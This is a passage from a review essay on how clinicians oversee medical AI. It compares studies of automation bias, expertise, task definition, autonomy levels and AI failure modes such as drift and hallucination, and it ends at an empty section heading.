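A fairer comparison comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. Participants counted as "deferential" if they got cases right only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). This is better evidence that training helps, but the effect is modest, and the measure tends to count poor diagnosticians as deferential. Someone who knows little about skin disease will probably misdiagnose the two or three cases the AI got wrong, whether or not they defer to it. This may partly explain why the deferential participants were also the weakest without AI.

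An earlier experiment seemed to show that experts are easily misled. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen them. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

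Experience helped in this study too. When the AI's advice was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. But they still got fewer than half of these mammograms right, so they were not much of a safeguard.

The two studies seem to conflict partly because they report their results differently. Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists' accuracy on mammograms when the AI's advice was right and when it was wrong, but did not measure their accuracy without advice. We therefore cannot tell how much of the 37-point gap for the most experienced radiologists came from wrong advice misleading them and how much from right advice helping them. Xu and colleagues compared physicians' accuracy before and after the advice. Among physicians who saw only the AI's prediction, the change in accuracy was about 35 points worse when the AI was wrong than when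 it was right, which is similar to the gap for the most experienced radiologists in the mammography study.

There are real differences as well, and any of them could matter:

- The radiologists were good at their task, so they had correct answers to lose. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories also shade into one another, which can make a wrong rating look like a reasonable difference of opinion.
- The radiologists had time to build up trust. They began with ten mammograms for which every suggestion was correct, and the wrong suggestions came later, in 12 of the next 40. The physicians met right and wrong advice mixed together.
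- Half the physicians gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which may make people less deferential.

Explanations probably do not account for the difference, because the physicians' accuracy held steady under wrong advice even when they saw a bare prediction.

Neither experiment took place in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion* treats results from single studies and simulated reading sessions as signals that need further testing, and that seems right for both experiments. In both, participants with more training did better after wrong advice. Neither establishes how large the protection is for a specialist who is good at the task and has come to trust the tool.

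### The good advice that experts turn down

Several studies contain enough detail to check whether experts also reject more good advice.

In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, the study of Barrett's oesophagus, experts resisted wrong AI advice about as often as non-experts. Four of the 22 endoscopists counted as experts. They kept a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong in 13 of 18 cases (72%), and the non-experts did so in 37 of 52 (71%). The experts accepted correct advice less often. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the AI was right, they corrected themselves in 16 of 57 cases (28%), compared with 70 of 183 (38%) for the non-experts.

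Scepticism therefore had a downside for the experts in this study and no measurable benefit, although four people are too few to say much about experts in general. In interviews afterwards, examiners often couldn't say why they had ignored the AI, and some said that it "did not feel right". A specialist's sense that something is wrong can be valuable, since much clinical knowledge is hard to put into words, but in this study it was often mistaken.

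Yi and colleagues found a more even trade-off among three professors of otology, five senior residents and five junior residents. When the AI disagreed with their first diagnosis, the professors accepted its advice in 65.8% of cases, senior residents in 84.0% and junior residents in 79.7%. The published counts also allow an estimate of how each group handled right and wrong advice.

| Group | Corrected a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right | Reached the right diagnosis when the AI was wrong |
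|---|---|---|
| Barrett's oesophagus, experts | 16 of 57 (28%) | 13 of 18 (72%) |
| Barrett's oesophagus, non-experts | 70 of 183 (38%) | 37 of 52 (71%) |
| Ear disease, professors | about 48 of 63 (76%) | about 11 of 13 (85%) |
| Ear disease, senior residents | about 152 of 168 (90%) | about 14 of 19 (74%) |
| Ear disease, junior residents | about 179 of 219 (82%) | about 8 of 17 (47%) |

The ear-disease figures are approximate and cover only the cases in which the clinician and the AI initially disagreed. They are based on the assumption that the AI was right whenever a clinician rejected its advice and ended up wrong. This is nearly always true, because the AI was wrong about only five of the 100 images.

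The professors were the best at resisting the AI's mistakes, and the junior residents were by far the worst. But the professors were also the most likely to reject a correction they needed. Because the AI was so accurate, rejecting its corrections lost them more correct diagnoses than resisting its mistakes saved. Over the whole test, the professors got 11 of 15 readings right when the AI was wrong, but they gave a wrong diagnosis in 27 readings when it was right. Their overall accuracy with AI was 89.7%, below the AI's own 95%. The senior residents were nearly 14 points behind the professors without AI but overtook them with it, reaching 93.8%.

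Some of those 27 errors may have had little to do with the AI. In about a dozen, the professor's diagnosis three months earlier had been correct and had matched the AI's. Yi and colleagues attribute such changes to the ordinary inconsistency of people reading the same image twice. There were only three professors, so one who was unusually stubborn or inconsistent could also have shifted the result.

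Whether the professors' caution helps depends on the AI. In a hypothetical comparison, two clinicians are each right in 80% of cases alone, and their errors are independent of the AI's. One responds to AI as the professors did and the other as the senior residents did. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the cautious clinician reaches about 94% accuracy and the trusting one about 96%. With an AI that is right only half the time, the cautious clinician reaches 81% and the trusting one 79%. They are equally accurate when the AI is right in about 75% of cases. Hospitals would hope to buy more accurate tools than that, so this kind of caution would usually reduce accuracy slightly. It would be more valuable if the AI's rare errors were unusually dangerous.

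A small study of autism diagnosis also suggests that expertise protects against wrong advice. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested software that underlines relevant behaviour in a child's medical record and suggests whether the child meets the criteria for autism. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians who had finished their medical training were right 67% of the time, and trainees were never right. When the suggestion was correct, trainees were right 69% of the time and fully trained clinicians 56%. However, the 21 clinicians judged only two cases each with the software, and the percentages imply that only about ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion.

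The pattern is not universal. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed pictures of children's eardrums to 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students. The participants diagnosed 21 pictures alone and then again with advice the researchers had invented, which was right for 18 pictures and wrong for three. Across all participants, A was about 51% and R about 46%. On an index of how far people stuck to wrong answers despite correct advice, where lower is better, the most experienced doctors did best with a score of 0.68, while medical students scored 1.1.

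These experienced doctors were mostly general practitioners. They may have been more willing than a professor of otology to accept correction about eardrums, since nobody expects them to be authorities on the subject. If so, reluctance to take good advice may have more to do with being the acknowledged expert than with being experienced.

### Years, skill and confidence

Researchers often use "expertise" to mean years of practice, skill at the task, or the confidence that tends to come with both. These three things can affect oversight quite differently.

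Years of practice are easy to record, which is probably why so many studies use them, but they are a poor guide. Hedman and colleagues point out that a long career is not the same as long experience with ears. They report that their most experienced group, with 11 or more years of clinical work, was "not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". Their own accuracy figures do not bear that out:

| Clinical experience | Accuracy on the three pictures before wrong advice | Accuracy after wrong advice |
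|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| 5 years or less | 40% | 24% |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |

The wrong advice lowered the most experienced doctors' accuracy by 20 percentage points, slightly more than the students' 18. The doctors lost a smaller share of their initial accuracy, about a third compared with half for the students. But they finished 19 points ahead mainly because they had started 21 points ahead, as they already knew more about these three eardrums, which were harder than the rest.

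Years of experience predicted little in other studies either. The Barrett's experts averaged 15 years of practice and the non-experts ten, but in the recorded decisions their diagnoses before AI were right about 71% and 68% of the time. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), an eye-tracking study of dermatologists, found no correlation between experience and how much participants gained when the AI explained its predictions. Columbia DBMI says that the resilience in Xu's study "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience", but the detailed results are less consistent. Participants with 10 to 20 years of medical experience were deferential less often than those with one to three years, by about 16 percentage points. Those with five to ten years, and those with more than 20, did not clearly differ from the group with one to three years.

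Skill at the exact task is more likely to be what protects people from wrong advice. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of physicians and students, participants who knew more about skin disease were 7.3 percentage points less likely to be deferential, after adjusting for years of experience and for being a physician. This difference is at least as large as the effect of being a physician. In the otology study, the professors resisted wrong advice best and were also the most accurate without AI.

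Skill may still not be enough protection. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), 18 clinicians used software to help label the medical terms in patients' notes. They usually noticed when the suggested labels were poor and searched for better ones. But when the software had already filled in some of the labels, they added fewer of their own, though they said in exit surveys that they had been thorough. Clinicians' prior skill at the task did not predict how much misplaced trust they showed. Their knowledge helped them correct the labels they were shown more than it helped them notice the ones that were missing.

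General habits of thought may matter too. In Xu's study, people who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, made up of arithmetic problems with a tempting wrong answer, were less likely to defer to the AI. Reflective thinking isn't specific to medicine, but researchers comparing senior and junior doctors could easily mistake its effect for that of clinical knowledge.

The Barrett's experts were more confident than the non-experts, whether or not they were right. When they changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, their average confidence rose from 3.1 to 5.1 on a 0-to-9 scale, although there were only ten such changes and the rise could be due to chance. In the autism study, clinicians who had finished their training were more confident than trainees, and confidence stayed high whether the software was right or wrong. If a hospital offered second opinions only when its doctors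 felt unsure, it would miss many of the cases where they need one.

In Hedman and colleagues' Swedish study, men were more confident than women (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 6), but their accuracy without AI was not significantly different. Both groups had the same score for being misled by wrong advice. When the advice was correct, however, the men held on to wrong answers more, with an index of 1.2 compared with 0.82 for the women. With AI, the women were more accurate, at 77% compared with 73%. The men's extra confidence did not protect them from wrong advice, and it led them to reject some good advice. This result may not hold everywhere, because one study in Jackson and colleagues' review found that people with higher self-confidence were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

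This casts doubt on the usual rule of assigning oversight to the most senior person. Senior people have more years of experience and usually more confidence, but a short test on cases like the ones the AI will handle would be a better measure of whether they can recognise a wrong answer. The example of Levy's clinicians suggests that even a good score is no guarantee.

### An experiment that would settle the question

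No study measures skill, years and confidence separately, gives all participants the same cases, and includes enough wrong advice to estimate A and R for each group. Such an experiment is feasible, and the studies above already contain most of its parts.

Researchers would first test each clinician without AI on a separate set of similar cases, and use that score rather than job title to measure skill. They would choose cases that skilled clinicians get right perhaps 70% to 80% of the time, so that wrong advice could noticeably lower accuracy and right advice could noticeably raise it. A task like the one Xu gave the physicians would be unsuitable, because almost everyone is wrong at first and wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy.

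In the main test, clinicians would give a diagnosis and a confidence rating, see the advice, and then give a final answer. For each case, each clinician would see, at random, correct advice, wrong advice, or no advice, only a second look at the case. Cases would then be equally difficult in all three conditions, unlike in the Swedish eardrum study. The second look without advice would show how often clinicians change their answers on their own, as the professors of otology seem to have done. The wrong advice should come from mistakes that real systems have made, because invented errors may be too easy to spot.

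Half the participants would first receive a long run of correct advice, as the radiologists did. If skilled clinicians reject wrong advice from an unfamiliar tool but accept it after fifty correct answers, their knowledge will protect patients least when the tool is good enough for daily use. Another group would need to see the advice from the start, since many clinics work that way.

The number of wrong-advice cases matters more than the total number of cases. A group needs about 100 decisions in which the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong to estimate R to within ten percentage points, and the Barrett's experts made 18. A group needs more than 100 if the same few people make all the decisions.

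If specialist knowledge works as Xu describes, more skilled clinicians should resist more wrong advice (R) than less skilled ones and accept at least as much correct advice (A), even when both groups have equal confidence and years in practice. If R rises with seniority while A falls, the experts are mostly harder to persuade, and a hospital could get much the same effect by telling junior doctors to be suspicious of the AI.

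## Does a clearly defined task make oversight easier?

Even skilled clinicians can check an AI's output only if they know what the output is supposed to show. They also need to know their own job, which might be to redo the AI's work, check a sample of it, or look for one kind of mistake. A hospital can define the AI's task clearly but leave the clinicians' task vague, or the reverse. For example, it might buy software to find fresh bleeding on head scans and then tell its radiologists only to "review the output".

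### What the AI is for

A stated intended use often lets clinicians judge, before they know the diagnosis, whether a case is the kind the software's makers had in mind. Gaube and colleagues use the example of an AI that looks for bleeding on head CT scans. They list conditions in which it may do badly, including movement during the scan, recent surgery, calcium deposits, and scanners or patients unlike those the makers used. A radiologist who knows the patient had brain surgery last week has a reason to doubt the AI's answer before looking at the region it marked.

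This check does not help if the makers aimed the software at the wrong target. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues described the classic case in their 2019 paper, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They studied commercial software that American health systems used to pick out patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

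The software predicted costs accurately for both Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to it. The software used predicted cost to score need, so it underestimated Black patients' needs. At the score where patients qualified automatically for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

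Comparing the scores with patients' later bills would have revealed nothing wrong. A doctor reviewing the selected patients could also have missed the mistake, because those patients really were ill and the mistake was in who had been left out. Doctors had the final say over who joined the programme, but they corrected only a small part of the imbalance. The researchers found the bias by comparing scores with measures of health in nearly 50,000 patients. When they changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%.

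In Fronteras Desk's *Experts*, Obermeyer and other specialists argue that developers should identify an AI's purpose and test whether it achieves that purpose. Obermeyer compares this with drug approval: "We don't tend to take Merck or Pfizer at their word." But the cost software would have passed such a test if its purpose had been defined as predicting cost. To be useful, the stated purpose has to be what the hospital wants for its patients, and the test has to measure that.

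A general-purpose chatbot may have no stated clinical purpose to test. The doctor supplies one with each question and can change it halfway through a conversation, from summarising a letter to suggesting a dose. The chatbot's answers look much the same for both tasks, although a mistake in the dose is far more dangerous.

Many doctors have some experience with AI tools. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu recruited 96 hospital physicians through a Chinese online platform for an experiment, and 79% of them had used AI tools for at least six months. This figure is a poor guide to how common chatbots are in clinics, because nearly nine in ten of these physicians were 40 or younger, all were willing to take part in an online experiment, and "AI tools" covers more than chatbots.

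General-purpose AI agents can also be equipped for particular healthcare jobs with ready-made packages called "skills". *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (2026) classifies 557 of these and rates 373 (67%) as ones that could inform, influence or drive a clinical decision. The figures count available skills, and clinicians may never use most of them. Unlike an open-ended chat tool, though, each skill at least names the task it is meant for.

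### What the overseer is for

Gaube and colleagues offer a template in which a hospital describes the AI's task and the overseer's task separately. In their head CT example, the AI's task is to help radiologists read scans quickly and accurately. The risks include missed bleeding, false alarms that lead to needless treatment, and urgent results that never reach the right person. The hospital can judge success by accuracy, patients' outcomes and the time it takes to report a scan.

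Oversight then gets its own entries, which depend on who is doing it:

| | Radiologist reading each scan | Senior radiologists and safety teams | Regulators and compliance officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent harm to the current patient | Find problems that single cases do not reveal | Enforce laws, standards and contracts |
| Goals | Spot wrong, misleading or incomplete output | Spot repeated errors, drift and disrupted work | Confirm that the hospital uses the AI as approved |
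| Outcomes | Safe diagnoses, corrected output, reports of recurring failures | Retrained models, redesigned alerts, better staff training | Verified compliance or mandatory corrections |
| Risks | Automation bias, alert fatigue, delay after a disagreement, doubt about when to step in | Slow recognition, faults that staff come to accept as normal, people leaving the problem to each other | Rules that lag behind the technology or lack clinical detail |

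The last row covers a problem that oversight plans often treat as harmless. For example, a radiologist who rereads every scan from scratch may delay the report on a patient who needs surgery.

Still, a completed template can leave the most important instruction vague. The example includes a warning about uncertainty over when to step in, but it mostly leaves radiologists free to accept, reject or ignore the AI's output. A hospital could be more specific, for instance by requiring a second reader whenever the AI reports bleeding and the radiologist sees none.

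Gaube and colleagues tried the template on four examples, including recruitment and automated insulin delivery. In the recruitment example, filling it in showed that two official overseers might each leave the work to the other. This is useful to know, but the researchers did not measure whether overseers who used the template caught more errors.

When their oversight task isn't clearly defined, people tend to do the job they already know. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with experience of marking student tests checked an AI's marks. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One participant knew that the task was to oversee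 the AI, but said that "because of the formatting of the answers, I reverted to old habits".

Participants then considered checking only some of the tests, but they disagreed about which ones. One focused on tests with full marks, looking for points the AI should not have given. Another wanted to make sure that no student failed because the AI had marked too strictly. Each would have missed many of the errors the other was looking for. Radiologists face a similar choice between rechecking scans the AI has cleared, to prevent missed bleeds, and rechecking those it has flagged, to prevent needless treatment.

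Faas and colleagues drew four needs from the discussions, which they did not rank: to understand one's role, to understand the AI, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with colleagues and the AI. When participants designed their own screens, two of the four groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests so that nobody would feel obliged to mark every test. One of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them.

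The participants were students and young researchers, and marking tests is very different from medicine. Faas and colleagues didn't report how many of the AI's errors participants caught with each approach. The workshops are good evidence that overseers want a clear role, but they don't show that a clear role improves oversight.

Liu and Wu's randomised experiment comes closer to testing that. The 96 physicians each diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from ChatGPT, and could revise their diagnosis if the two differed. The researchers varied only what they told the physicians about responsibility:

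- Physicians who received no statement about responsibility were right in 59.2% of cases.
- Those with full responsibility for the diagnosis were right in 59.6%.
- Those who shared responsibility equally were right in 49.6%, though the difference from the first group could be due to chance.
- Those who received a reminder of their responsibility when they and ChatGPT disagreed were right in 71.7%, which was 12.5 percentage points above the first group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7).

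A reminder at the moment of disagreement lets doctors know when to look harder, which they don't learn from being told that they are responsible for a decision. The group with shared responsibility and the group with reminders both changed their diagnoses more often than the first group, so the difference between these two groups' results must have come mainly from which diagnoses they changed.

The study had 24 physicians in each group and only ten exam-style cases, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and it may be smaller in a busy clinic. This kind of reminder also does not help with errors that the doctor and the AI share.

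### How much the AI may do

An overseer's job also depends on whether the AI gives advice or acts on it. Liu and Liu (2026) propose five levels of clinical autonomy in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. The examples in this table are invented, and all concern a drug dose for a patient with failing kidneys.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Provides information | Displays the patient's kidney results beside the dosing guideline |
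| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends an action | Suggests a lower dose, which the doctor may prescribe |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action for approval | Fills in the new prescription and waits for the doctor to approve it |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits | Lowers the dose within an agreed range without asking each time |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care and adapts it over time | Adjusts the treatment for months as the patient's condition changes |

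Two of the steps change the overseer's work most. From A1 to A2, the AI starts to prepare actions that take effect once a clinician approves them, so the clinician has to check the prescription itself, including details such as the units, as well as the idea behind it. From A2 to A3, clinicians no longer approve each case and can review an action only after it happens. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* similarly distinguishes drafting a set of orders for approval from placing them. It argues that oversight matters most just before a serious or irreversible action, and less as a nominal final review.

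Liu and Liu assign a level to a particular task and action within a particular workflow. One product might display test results at A0, recommend doses at A1 and send appointment reminders at A3. Labelling the whole product A3 would wrongly suggest that it may change doses unsupervised, while labelling it A1 would hide that nobody approves the reminders. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* makes the related point that a highly capable system may still have little authority if a clinician must approve every action in advance.

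The Utah prescription pilot shows that the level can change while the software's task stays the same. In the first phase, a practitioner authorises every renewal, which corresponds to A2. The task will move to A3 once physicians review renewals only afterwards. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the state's draft rules for clinical AI, which also classify systems by what they do before a clinician decides.

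In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and Porter (2025) propose letting the AI's level of autonomy depend on the patient too. The AI would handle some cases alone, as in Rajpurkar and Topol's case allocation, but would assist clinicians with the rest.

Hospitals could use the same approach to give a chatbot a clear purpose, one task at a time. In *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, Pan, Liu and Liu (2026) suggest dividing clinical work into small tasks and deciding for each what the AI may do and who must check it. For a summary of past test results, the clinician would look for omissions and out-of-date information. For a list of possible diagnoses, the clinician would reason independently and then explicitly accept, change or reject the suggestions. The AI could schedule routine follow-up under agreed rules, and staff would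 monitor the results later. For chemotherapy doses, it could provide only information or options. A task would move to a stricter category if the patient became unstable or the records were incomplete.

A task with low autonomy can still carry high risk. Bad advice about chemotherapy at A1 could kill a patient if the doctor followed it, whereas a mistaken reminder at A3 would usually be a nuisance. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare*, the largest group, 110 of the 557 skills, carried out limited digital tasks that could influence a clinician's decision without acting on a patient directly. It is not yet known whether different people would assign the same level to the same task, and Liu and Liu call for independent studies. If two departments classified the same dosing tool differently, the levels would add to the confusion.

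### What 140 studies found

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. They concluded that researchers had shown benefits most consistently in diagnostic interpretation, such as reading scans. They also thought the benefits were clearest when AI helped with a clearly defined step and a clinician kept responsibility for the final decision.

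That sounds like strong support for narrow tasks. However, positive results were about equally common in every kind of work they examined:

| Kind of work | Studies | Studies with positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Administration and documentation | 11 | 9 (82%) |
| Diagnostic interpretation | 88 | 75 (85%) |
| Screening and triage | 20 | 17 (85%) |
| Treatment decisions and planning | 26 | 23 (88%) |

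Some studies appear in more than one row.

The evidence on diagnosis stands out because there is more of it and the methods are more uniform. In 67 of the 88 diagnostic studies, researchers compared clinicians working with and without AI, and many of these tasks had a known right answer. In treatment planning, a "positive" result might be defined much more loosely. In 16 of the 26 treatment-planning studies, researchers counted factors such as workload, trust or perceived usefulness as part of success, and they used patients' clinical outcomes in only four.

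Strong and colleagues did not formally assess the risk of bias in the studies, and they think positive findings are probably over-represented. They also grouped studies by type of clinical work, not by how narrow the task was. Deciding whether an X-ray shows a broken hip is a narrow diagnostic task, but finding out why a patient is breathless is also diagnosis and can involve the whole medical record. The review therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from the tasks being narrow.

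AI does not help with some narrow tasks. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays for set findings, and their performance did not improve on average with AI. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, collaboration worked best when the clinician was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI predictions made performance worse, even though the task was equally well defined in both situations. Narrow tools can also create work. Strong and colleagues, citing a study of software that looks for brain aneurysms, report that frequent false alarms added to reviewers' burden.

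### Safer, or only easier to measure?

A sceptic could say that narrow tasks look safer mainly because researchers can measure how well an AI performs them. If an AI reports bleeding, a later scan or an expert panel can usually establish whether it was right. If it recommends a treatment plan and the patient gets worse, that doesn't show the plan was wrong, because the patient might have got worse under any plan.

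Poor measurement can also make the broad task look safer than it is. Suppose one AI makes 100 errors reading 1,000 head scans and another makes 100 errors writing 1,000 treatment plans, and reviewers catch 60 errors in each. Of the 40 they miss, later evidence reveals 36 in the scan readings but only 8 in the plans. The hospital's records will show more than four times as many missed errors for scans, although the reviewers did equally well on both tasks.

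The bias in published experiments is more likely to favour the narrow task, because a researcher can prove that reviewers caught 60 wrong scan results but may struggle to prove that they caught 60 wrong treatment plans. The sceptic's explanation fits well with the findings of Strong and colleagues, who found a larger and more consistent body of evidence for diagnosis but not a higher rate of positive results.

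Even so, easily measured results are a safety advantage in themselves. Radiologists who learn the next day that they wrongly overruled the AI can adjust, whereas doctors who never learn which of the treatment plans they approved were mistaken have little chance to improve. A hospital that knows its error rate can also see when it rises. Gaube and colleagues list feedback on past outcomes among the things that help overseers interpret what they see.

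### What a narrow purpose leaves out

A narrow purpose can also draw attention away from everything else. An AI that checks only for bleeding may correctly report none on a scan that shows a tumour. Displaying that result as "normal" would be dangerously misleading, whereas "no bleeding detected" reminds the radiologist how little the AI has checked.

The order in which radiologists read scans can harm patients even if they read each one perfectly. Suppose the AI moves three scans with suspected bleeding to the front of the queue. A patient with dangerous swelling but no bleeding, whose scan would have been first, is now fourth. The AI and the radiologists may all have done their tasks correctly, and checking the AI's accuracy on bleeding would not reveal the delay.

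Broader tools leave things out too, and their omissions can be harder to predict. Pan and colleagues describe a physician who asks an AI to summarise the history of a breathless patient and suggest causes. The summary reads well, but it leaves out a recent change of medication and combines several unlikely diagnoses into a convincing account. The physician may spend time checking those diagnoses and never think about the medication change. The clinicians in Levy's study had a similar weakness on a much simpler task, correcting poor labels more reliably than they noticed missing ones.

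One advantage of the narrow tool is that its makers can say in advance what it ignores. A radiologist can learn once that the software does not look for tumours or swelling, and then check for them on every scan. Nobody can list in advance what an AI-written summary will leave out, because it might omit anything. The advantage lasts only as long as staff remember what the software ignores, so the hospital has to keep that information visible in daily work.

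### A fairer comparison

The existing studies differ in their tasks, AI systems, participants and measures of success, so they can't isolate the effect of a clear task. A better experiment would give radiologists of similar skill the same head scans and the same AI. Half would see only the AI's answer about bleeding, and half would see a full draft report containing that answer. Within each half, some would be told to "review the AI's output", and others would be told exactly which errors to look for and what to do if they disagree with it.

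Every radiologist would then write a complete report. Judges who did not know which version the radiologist had seen would compare each report with follow-up scans and medical records, looking for every important finding, including those unrelated to bleeding. A set of 200 scans might include 30 where the AI's answer about bleeding is wrong and another 30 where it is correct but the scan shows some other serious problem.

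If the narrow tool makes oversight easier, radiologists who use it should correct more of the 30 wrong answers without missing more of the 30 other problems. If they correct more but also miss more, the narrow purpose has only shifted their errors from the wrong answers to the other problems. If the two versions perform alike under the same judges, the apparent advantage of narrow tasks probably comes from how oversight was measured. The precise instructions might also help equally with both versions, and a hospital could then improve oversight by rewriting a page of guidance without replacing its software.

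## Does knowing how AI fails help clinicians catch errors?

Courses about AI have not stopped doctors from following its wrong advice. Warnings about the particular case worked better in one recent trial. Citations and explanations can make both right and wrong answers more convincing. All these remedies are meant to address AI-specific dynamics, the failures and influences that neither clinical skill nor a well-defined task prepares people for.

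### Failures that clinical training does not cover

A machine-learning model applies patterns from old records to new patients, and drift occurs when conditions change between the two. *Clinical cognition in the age of cardiovascular AI* (Krieger, 2026) mentions software that checks electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) for signs of a weak left ventricle. The software has to stay accurate when the hospital's devices, data systems or patients change. Suppose a hospital buys new ECG machines that smooth the signal slightly more. Many tracings now lack the faint pattern the software depends on, so it begins to clear patients whose hearts are failing. The results still arrive in the same format, with confidence percentages as high as before, and nothing about the patient would make a cardiologist suspect the new machines.

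Some models are wrong about certain patients from the first day because the training records contained few people like them. Krieger warns that a model from a specialist hospital may fail in primary care, and that a coronary risk model based mainly on people of European ancestry may give the wrong risks in mixed populations. Models can also be wrong about difficult cases. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, examined a system that finds the most similar earlier patients, estimates the risk of death under 12 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, and recommends the combination with the lowest risk. In records of 6,928 patients, its choices looked better overall than those of the treating doctors. That advantage disappeared among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems,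 and among those for whom a wide range of treatments was reasonable. Severity of illness alone did not remove it. A patient with an odd combination of problems presumably has few close matches, so the system bases its estimate on patients who were not very similar.

Good scores on public tests can hide this weakness. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) found that models with moderate accuracy on public sets of skin cases did much worse on real consultations. The referring clinician's notes improved their accuracy, but the models often relied too heavily on notes that were incomplete or misleading.

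Language models can invent facts, often called hallucinations, because they produce a likely continuation of the text so far, and a likely sentence may be false. Suppose a doctor asks for a summary of a record that doesn't mention allergies. Many summaries contain the phrase "no known drug allergies", so the model may add it. A junior doctor who had forgotten to ask about allergies would more probably leave a gap, which a senior colleague would notice.

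The model can also write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. Orson Xu warns in Columbia DBMI's article that "the fluency of the answer can hide the uncertainty underneath it". If the model mistakes ringworm for eczema, its explanation may accurately describe the rash as red, scaly and itchy, which fits both diagnoses. A human colleague who was guessing might hesitate, but the AI's prose reads much the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

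A long run of correct outputs builds trust, sometimes more than it should. If software reads 50 head scans correctly in a row, its true error rate could still be as high as 6%, since a tool with that error rate would have about a 5% chance of such a run. Most of the 50 scans will also be ordinary, so they reveal little about how the software handles unusual patients. After such a run, the radiologist may check less carefully. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built this kind of trust in their mammography experiment.

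### What a training course leaves undone

The most direct evidence on training comes from a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

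Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). It was probably much wider in the three flawed cases, at about 28 points if the errors did no harm in the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so those who did probably lost even more.

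All the participants were trained, so the trial shows that a course does not remove the problem. It cannot show that the course had no effect, because untrained physicians might have done even worse. The gap between the groups includes both the harm from the bad advice and the missed benefit of good advice that the second group never received. The trial cannot separate the two because it had no group working without AI.

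A few studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues looked at AI knowledge more directly. Teaching clinicians about AI did not change how much they trusted it. Knowledge of AI made no difference to performance in one study and was associated with worse performance in another. In the second study, people more familiar with AI also considered the tool more useful, which may partly explain their worse performance.

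Doctors cannot learn from a general course on AI which particular recommendations are wrong. Krieger wants training to cover which data a particular tool uses and omits, how it fails and when to override it. A cardiologist who knows that ECG software has never been tested with the new machines has reason to doubt its results from them. Such training could plausibly help clinicians catch errors, but this has not been proven. Even general training is uncommon. In a French survey of cardiovascular staff that Krieger cites, only 7.8% had any formal training in AI.

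Researchers would have to randomly assign clinicians to training or no training to find out what it achieves, then give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong AI advice. They would need to measure how often clinicians accept good advice as well as how often they reject bad advice, because a course that merely made them suspicious would lead them to reject more of both.

### Warnings about the case at hand

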